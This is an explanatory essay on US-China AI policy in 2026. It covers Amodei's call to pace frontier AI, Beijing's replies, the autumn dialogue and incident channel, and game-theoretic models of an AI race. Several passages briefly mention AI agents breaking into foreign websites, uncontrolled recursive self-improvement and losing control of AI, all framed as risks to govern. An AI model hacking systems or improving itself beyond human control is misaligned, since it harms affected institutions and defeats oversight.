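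China's first replies to Amodei were hostile, but they mostly avoided the question of whether AI should slow down. His essay had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. The *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook". The commerce ministry took it as further proof that America wanted technological hegemony. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that it was one executive's essay and not American policy.

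Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, objected in the *Global Times* that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like while America was restricting China's access to computing power.

The objection is fair, since Amodei's plan asks China to accept limits and stay behind. But these replies are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to equal limits on both countries, which Amodei did not offer. Even equal limits would favour the leader, because if both countries halved their pace, China would still be behind when the agreement ended. A government that wanted to lead would probably demand something in return, such as chips, while one that preferred second place might accept gladly.

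Beijing has people who could negotiate about frontier risks. In February 2025 several Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as the counterpart of the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures included Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and advised the government. At that time it did not seem designed to test frontier models itself, which would limit its use in checking whether Chinese companies kept to an agreement.

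### The talks of autumn 2026

American and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations shortly before Xi visited Washington in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two governments then agreed to continue talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Washington named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected America's wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, so China's acceptance of the name is not evidence that it expects superintelligence.

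For the channel to work, Paul Triolo told VOA, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree how serious an incident must be before they warn each other. One likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in the other country. Kyle Chan suggested an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought these modest results might be close to the most that relations currently allow, partly because China is near enough to believe it can catch up.

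Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a slightly wider agenda in November. He expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Testing would be a natural basis for pacing, since a government must learn that a model is dangerous before it can decide to delay it.

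Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent later told CNBC that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reported that no written statement from the meeting included this, so the claim rests on Bessent's account. Washington issued the new rule on renting chips abroad three days before the meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. But neither Trump's opening remarks to Xi nor the Chinese summary of the meeting mentioned AI chips, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

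At APEC, Xi asked the other leaders to unite in keeping trade and technology open (Associated Press, *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk*, 2026), while Trump told them that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence (The Daily Jagran, 2026). Later that month in Wuzhen, Premier Li Qiang said that humans must stay in control of intelligent machines and warned against a "digital iron curtain". His speech shows how Beijing combines safety with a demand for access. Trump's position makes it easy for Beijing to support global governance, because nobody is asking it to sign a binding limit.

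None of the announced agreements slows down AI in either country. A limit would also be hard to check. Amodei has proposed four levels of cooperation with China, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* One level would limit how fast AI could improve itself, modelled on the SALT treaties, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The article objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Inspectors inside the data centres might solve this, but neither country has agreed to admit the other's.

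### Policies that follow from each view

American policy towards China depends heavily on which view is correct. The table lists the policies that follow from each view, though not everyone who holds a view supports the policies listed for it.

| View | Chip export controls | An American crash programme | Agreements with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Tighten them | Worth considering | Only where inspectors can check |
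| Diffusion | Limit them to military uses and dangerous abilities | No; spend the money on adoption | Good prospects on safety and incidents |
| Close-second | Less useful than protection against copying | No; Chinese laboratories would follow | Joint pacing, with America slowing first |
| Constraint | Keep them while Chinese chips are inferior | Unnecessary while the controls work | Offer chips in exchange for limits |

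Anthropic wants tighter controls on computing power, stronger action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies, hoping to secure a commanding lead by 2028. The first two policies make most sense if China would otherwise catch up. Anthropic argues that a large lead is needed because a close race would be destabilising, an argument that doesn't depend on Beijing wanting first place. A China content to be a close second could worry Washington almost as much as one trying to lead, since a Chinese laboratory a few weeks behind would leave little room for caution.

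In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) supports both export controls and talks, praises the incident channel, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. This combination makes sense on the constraint view, since the controls would hold China back while America slowed down. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to build its own chips faster, so the combination may work for only a few years.

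Trump suggested a looser policy in November, when he told Fox News that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Judging by its treatment of the H200, which was offered on similar terms, Beijing would probably refuse many of the Blackwells.

One wrong policy would also do more harm than the other. If Washington set up an incident channel with China when China was secretly racing, it would lose little and might still avert an accident. If it launched a crash programme against China when China was not racing, it would needlessly take on most of the dangers of a race and would probably draw China into one.

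### How a mistaken belief can start a race

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each country had reason to race whatever the other did. With slightly different payoffs, each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose each country gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3, because it wins but might lose control of its own AI, and the other gets 0. Neither country then wants to race if it trusts the other to hold back.

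If America thinks there is a probability p that China will race, it can expect 4(1 − p) from holding back and 3(1 − p) + 2p from racing. Holding back is better only if p is below one-third. Suppose China doesn't intend to race but American officials put the probability at 50 percent. They expect 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so they race. Chinese officials see this and now expect 0 from holding back and 2 from racing, so they race too, and the American officials appear to have been right.

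*The New Indian Express* describes a more elaborate model in a preprint from KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit. In one outcome, the leader pauses and the country behind sprints to overtake it. The article argues that Amodei assumes this outcome and tries to prevent it by restricting chips. In the model, the country behind stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. If the model is right, showing Beijing detailed evidence from incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face might do more good than further chip controls. Xi's remarks in July about losing control of AI suggest he might be receptive.

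In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that thought its rival was about to gain permanent power over it might attack data centres or seize chips while it still could. A larger lead would then make America less safe for a time.

China already shows some evidence of this cycle. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on embodied AI at an institute in Shenzhen, told the *Global Times* that describing AI as decisive for national security turns an AI company into "strategic infrastructure". Governments protect and direct strategic infrastructure, and China's proposed controls on its best models are a small step toward doing so. American export controls have also strengthened Beijing's case for making its own chips, although it already wanted to do that before 2022.

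China's State Council set its goal of world leadership in AI in 2017, well before American politicians were discussing AGI, so American talk of a race cannot be the only cause of China's ambition. That talk has also not yet led to a Chinese crash programme, and American officials who think one is inevitable should be able to explain why it has not begun.
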